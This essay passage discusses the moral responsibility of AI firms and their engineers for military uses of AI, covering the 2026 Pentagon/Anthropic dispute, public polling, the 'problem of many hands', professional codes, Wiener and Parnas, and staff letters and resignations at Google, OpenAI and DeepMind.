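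Even a good law settles only what the customer may do. The supplier still has to decide what to help with, as Dow did when it made napalm, and a customer's promise to act lawfully offers little reassurance if the supplier has reason to expect careless strikes. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026), written by specialists in the legal review of weapons, describes the dispute as one about legal, safety and ethical guardrails together, a wider question than whether a given use is legal.

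Contracts are a weak substitute for better laws, because they bind only the firms that sign them and the customer can look for a more accommodating supplier. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised the companies' stand but said that people's rights and safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law. If they did, "any lawful use" would exclude those uses for every supplier, and the objection that nobody elected Anthropic would no longer apply. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such limits.

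### What Americans told pollsters

In a March poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 American adults which of two statements came closer to their view. Of these, 25% would let the military use such tools "any way it wants", 44% preferred to let the companies limit military use of their products, and 32% were not sure. The margin of error was 3.4 points. Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%.

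The wording probably helped the companies, because the Pentagon had asked for any *lawful* use, which sounds much more reasonable than "any way it wants". But ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults the day before Anthropic's refusal, used different wording and got a similar result. It found that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access.

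In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. That is hard to reconcile with the "just a supplier" defence, though someone can think that a company should set limits without blaming it for every harm that falls outside them. On weapons, respondents were more cautious than Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon and close to Amodei's position. Forty-nine per cent supported research on AI-controlled weapons but opposed deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment.

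## The engineer inside the firm

A company's executives decide whether to sign a contract with an army, and its engineers do the work. If that work contributes to a wrong, the executives can point out that they didn't build the software, and the engineers can point out that they didn't choose the customer.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose that nobody at the AI developer in the warehouse case deliberately hid the failed test. Four employees can still blame one another for what happened. One engineer chose training images with too few shelters. A second noticed during testing that the model sometimes mistook shelters for arms depots, and put the error rate in an appendix. A manager cut the appendix to shorten the report, and a salesperson told the air force that the model had passed.

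In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution, knowledge and freedom to act. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what subordinates did and what leaders could not have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the plan through.

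*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) finds the same problem in AI targeting. Designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders each handle part of the process, and none may fully "own" the outcome, which lets a state blame civilian deaths on an algorithm's errors. The paper is about Israel's conduct in Gaza, but any large software project divides its work in a similar way.

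A person's blame for a harm does not shrink just because more people share it. If two guards fall asleep on duty and someone murders their prisoner, each is as much to blame as a guard who slept alone, since either could have prevented it. Dividing the fourteen deaths in the warehouse equally among a team of 200 would give each person 0.07 of a death, and hiring another 200 people would halve that figure, although nobody would have behaved any better. Courts do divide compensation, because the victims' families should receive the money only once, but blame has no fixed total to divide.

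Each person is therefore fully responsible for their own part, but the parts are not equal. The engineer who reported the error in an appendix should have made it more prominent. The manager who cut the appendix without reading it did worse, and the salesperson should not have announced a pass without asking what the tests had found.

People can all act reasonably and still produce a bad result. The training team and the testers may each have had good reason to think that the other team was handling the check for shelters. The fault then lies mainly with whoever organised the work without assigning that check to either team. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the gap between analysts and the targeting database, Minab may have been such a case. A firm can reduce this risk by naming one person who must approve how its software handles outdated records before anyone uses it.

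### What the professional codes require

Engineers also belong to a profession, and its societies publish codes of ethics. The codes of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical engineers, both require members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An earlier version of the IEEE code, which Fichtelberg quoted in 2006, called only for decisions "consistent with" public safety. The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which dates from 2018, calls on computing professionals to make the public good their central concern.

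Fichtelberg's complaint that such codes leave out the problems of weapons work is still fair for those of the NSPE and the IEEE. The ACM has partly answered it with a code that now covers systems designed to cause harm and requires the people responsible for them to ensure that the harm is ethically justified and as small as possible. But the code gives no test for when harm is justified. A member who builds targeting software has to find one elsewhere, and Fichtelberg would point them to the ethics of war.

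The word "public" is harder to interpret. If it means the people of the engineer's own country, the codes would allow an American engineer to ignore the children in Minab, just as they would allow a dam that was safe for Americans but likely to flood a Mexican town. If it means everyone, including enemy soldiers, no engineer could build a rifle without breaking the codes, yet these societies have many members in the defence industry. The ACM's code comes closest to the wider meaning, since it treats all people as having a stake in computing.

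The philosopher Michael Davis suggested that the public consists of people whose lack of information, knowledge or time leaves them vulnerable to what engineers do for their employers. This definition clearly includes foreign civilians near a target. It may also include soldiers on the engineer's own side, who rely on the equipment, and enemy soldiers. The most workable reading is that enemy soldiers do belong to the public, but that the ethics of war permits some harm to them while they are fighting. It doesn't permit cruelty or attacks on those who have surrendered.

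Under the NSPE code, engineers whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. In military work the obvious outside authority is the government, which is often also the client. An American contractor's employee can still go to an inspector general or a member of Congress. But the codes are hard to enforce. A society can expel a member, and state boards can discipline licensed engineers, but most engineers in American industry, and nearly all software developers, work without a licence.

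### What an engineer can do

Suppose an engineer at the AI developer discovers that the model mistakes one shelter in fifty for an arms depot, and that nobody has told the air force.

Staying silent protects the engineer's job and lets everyone else plead ignorance. If testing the model is part of that job, silence also contributes to the harm, because the air force will take it as a sign that the model works.

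It is usually right to object inside the firm first, since the managers may not know about the problem. If the objection is in writing, the firm can no longer claim ignorance. But an engineer who objects, loses the argument and keeps improving the same software is still contributing to the problem.

An engineer who refuses a task no longer takes part in that work, though a colleague may take it over. Refusing has more effect if few others can do the job or if several engineers refuse together.

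The engineer could also speak out, starting with the air force, which can stop using the model and has good reason to want to know. Going to the press is harder to justify, because details of how a targeting system fails could help an enemy and disclosing classified information can be a crime. Even where other people's safety outweighs loyalty to the firm, the engineer must have the facts right and reveal no more than necessary.

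Resigning ends the engineer's future contributions but does not repair the model. If the engineer leaves without telling anyone about the shelters, the families are in as much danger as before, and a colleague who stays and reports the fault does more for them.

### Wiener and Parnas

Norbert Wiener spent part of the Second World War working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. After the war, an engineer on a guided missile project asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

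Wiener acknowledged that the engineer was free to ask the government for the paper, so he knew that his refusal might not keep it from anyone. He was refusing to take part himself, much as Bernard Williams thought George could refuse the job in the weapons laboratory. One of Wiener's reasons is weaker now, because he thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and some of today's can hit a single building. His other reason, that he did not trust the people who would use his work, doesn't depend on how accurate missiles are.

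David Parnas had no objection to military work and had advised the US Navy on aircraft software. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used in a real attack, against weapons and decoys whose behaviour its designers could not know in advance, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. He concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust it.

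Some colleagues replied that the money would pay for useful research whether or not the shield worked. Parnas thought it dishonest to take money for a system that he believed could not do what the president had promised. To those who said his resignation would not stop the programme, he answered that one person's decision not to litter won't clean the streets, but the streets will stay dirty unless individuals make that decision. The comparison is weak when an engineer is easy to replace, but it was stronger in his case because the government needed experts to vouch for the shield and there were few of them.

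Wiener objected to what the customer might do, while Parnas objected that the product would not work as promised. An engineer who supports the war can still make Parnas's objection. It is also harder to dismiss as an unelected person's opinion on foreign policy, because engineers are the right people to ask whether software works. The engineer who knows about the misidentified shelters can insist that the air force be told without taking a view on whether the war is just.

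### Letters and resignations in 2026

Staff at AI firms tried most of these options in 2026. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI had already signed its agreement.

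When news leaked that Google was close to a deal of its own, about 600 employees signed a letter asking its leaders to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, but Google had signed the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Nearly 200 DeepMind workers had signed an earlier letter against military contracts in 2024, according to TIME, but that had not kept the company out of such work either.

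In 2018, by contrast, Google gave up Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened staff, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms in 2026, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the one company that refused. A protest in 2026 therefore had to outweigh the risk of similar punishment as well as the value of a contract, which was all it had to outweigh in 2018.

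Caitlin Kalinowski's departure from OpenAI in March was the first prominent resignation. She left because, she wrote, surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), and stressed that she objected to the process, not to particular executives. Like Parnas, she could support defence work and still think this project badly prepared. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear. It also said she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division but had not led it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

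Several people left Google over its April contract. They included a director, the subject of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, left DeepMind in October. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), Kirsch thought that Google had no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of what it did.

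Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently and came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The day after the April deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. If she worked only on power grids, she contributed very little to any strike, so complicity does not explain well why she had to leave. She can more plausibly say that she did not want to give her labour and her name to a company whose direction she thought wrong. That is a good reason to leave, but it does not mean that colleagues who stayed to work on power grids did anything wrong.

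Speaking out also carried a risk. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google said it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Even if those channels work well, they only let employees raise objections with the company, and in this case Google already knew what its staff objected to.

The most detailed account of trying to change the decision from inside comes from Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had complained that Google "can't veto usage" and resigned after the deal. Turner reasoned that Google could spare a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the red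 lines. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief, and The New York Times reported that the employees' part in the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. It required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation, but allowed missile defence. A seven-member body would review contracts and could delay them by no more than ten days. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, referred the proposal to two policy officials. By Turner's account, nobody had evaluated it when Google signed. Turner admits that readers cannot check his reports of private conversations.

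Other DeepMind employees in Britain are seeking a formal say. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% backed seeking union recognition in a vote limited to the Communication Workers Union's members there. They want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two unions asked a government committee on 12 November to order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said that about 1,200 people would soon vote.

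A right to refuse would let engineers like Liguori keep their jobs without doing work they think is wrong. On its own, it probably would not stop a project, because managers could give the task to someone else. The ethics body might do more if it could see the contracts and the company had to answer its objections.

### Staying to have influence

Hassabis has defended working from the inside. He told a biographer that after failing to win DeepMind a separate legal structure within Google, he decided to build trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. The argument is reasonable in principle, because if everyone with doubts resigns, only people without doubts will be left to make the decisions. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that there was a "pipeline" of early-career people who could replace those who left.

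Turner replies that having senior people inside the company achieved nothing when it mattered, because Google's contract contains no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. He infers from this that none of them threatened to leave. That goes too far, because a threat can fail, and after what happened to Anthropic, Google's management may have decided that losing a few of them was the smaller loss. Restraint from inside did work at least once, when Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review. But that review stopped one weapons project, and the contract lets the customer use a general model for many, so anyone who stayed to restrain military use had a good reason to reconsider in April.

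The hope of changing a firm from inside is a good reason to stay if the engineer can name something they might change, has tried to change it, and would leave if certain things happened. It is an excuse if they always expect to have influence later. An engineer who stays for six months to get a warning about outdated records into the software can check at the end whether it is there. The general claim "I can do more good inside" has no such test. Anyone who relies on it should also consider what their work contributes in the meantime, since an engineer who wins a small safeguard while making the targeting software twice as useful may have made things worse.

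A public promise adds an obligation. Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge, as Dean and Hassabis did, should explain how staying is consistent with it, say they no longer hold to it, or resign. A signer could fairly answer that a contract that fails to rule out autonomous weapons is not a contract to build them. But others relied on the pledge, so a signer owes them that answer in public. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean has since left to start a company that Google will invest in, but does not connect the move with the Pentagon deal.

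### What a junior engineer owes

A lead usually knows more than a junior engineer about what a project is for, decides who does what, and is harder to replace. Leads also tend to have savings and other job offers. They therefore have more responsibility. A lead should find out how the customer will use the software, make sure somebody is assigned to test for the worst mistakes, and take objections to their superiors. If the firm ignores a grave danger, a lead has much less excuse for staying than a junior engineer with rent to pay.

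A junior engineer is obliged to work honestly, make a reasonable effort to learn what the work is for, and report any serious fault. Nobody at any level may falsify a test or knowingly help with an atrocity. But a new graduate who stays at a firm with a doubtful contract has done little wrong if their own work is harmless and they have no say over the contract. The Hamburg court's adviser took a similar view of the gassing technician, who had no influence over sales.

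Rank matters only because it usually brings knowledge and influence. If the most junior tester is the only person who has noticed that the model mistakes shelters for depots, that tester has a stronger duty to speak than the chief executive, who has no reason to suspect it. Once the tester has clearly reported the fault to someone with the power to fix it, most of the duty passes to that person. If nothing happens and the air force is about to use the model, the tester should tell the air force.
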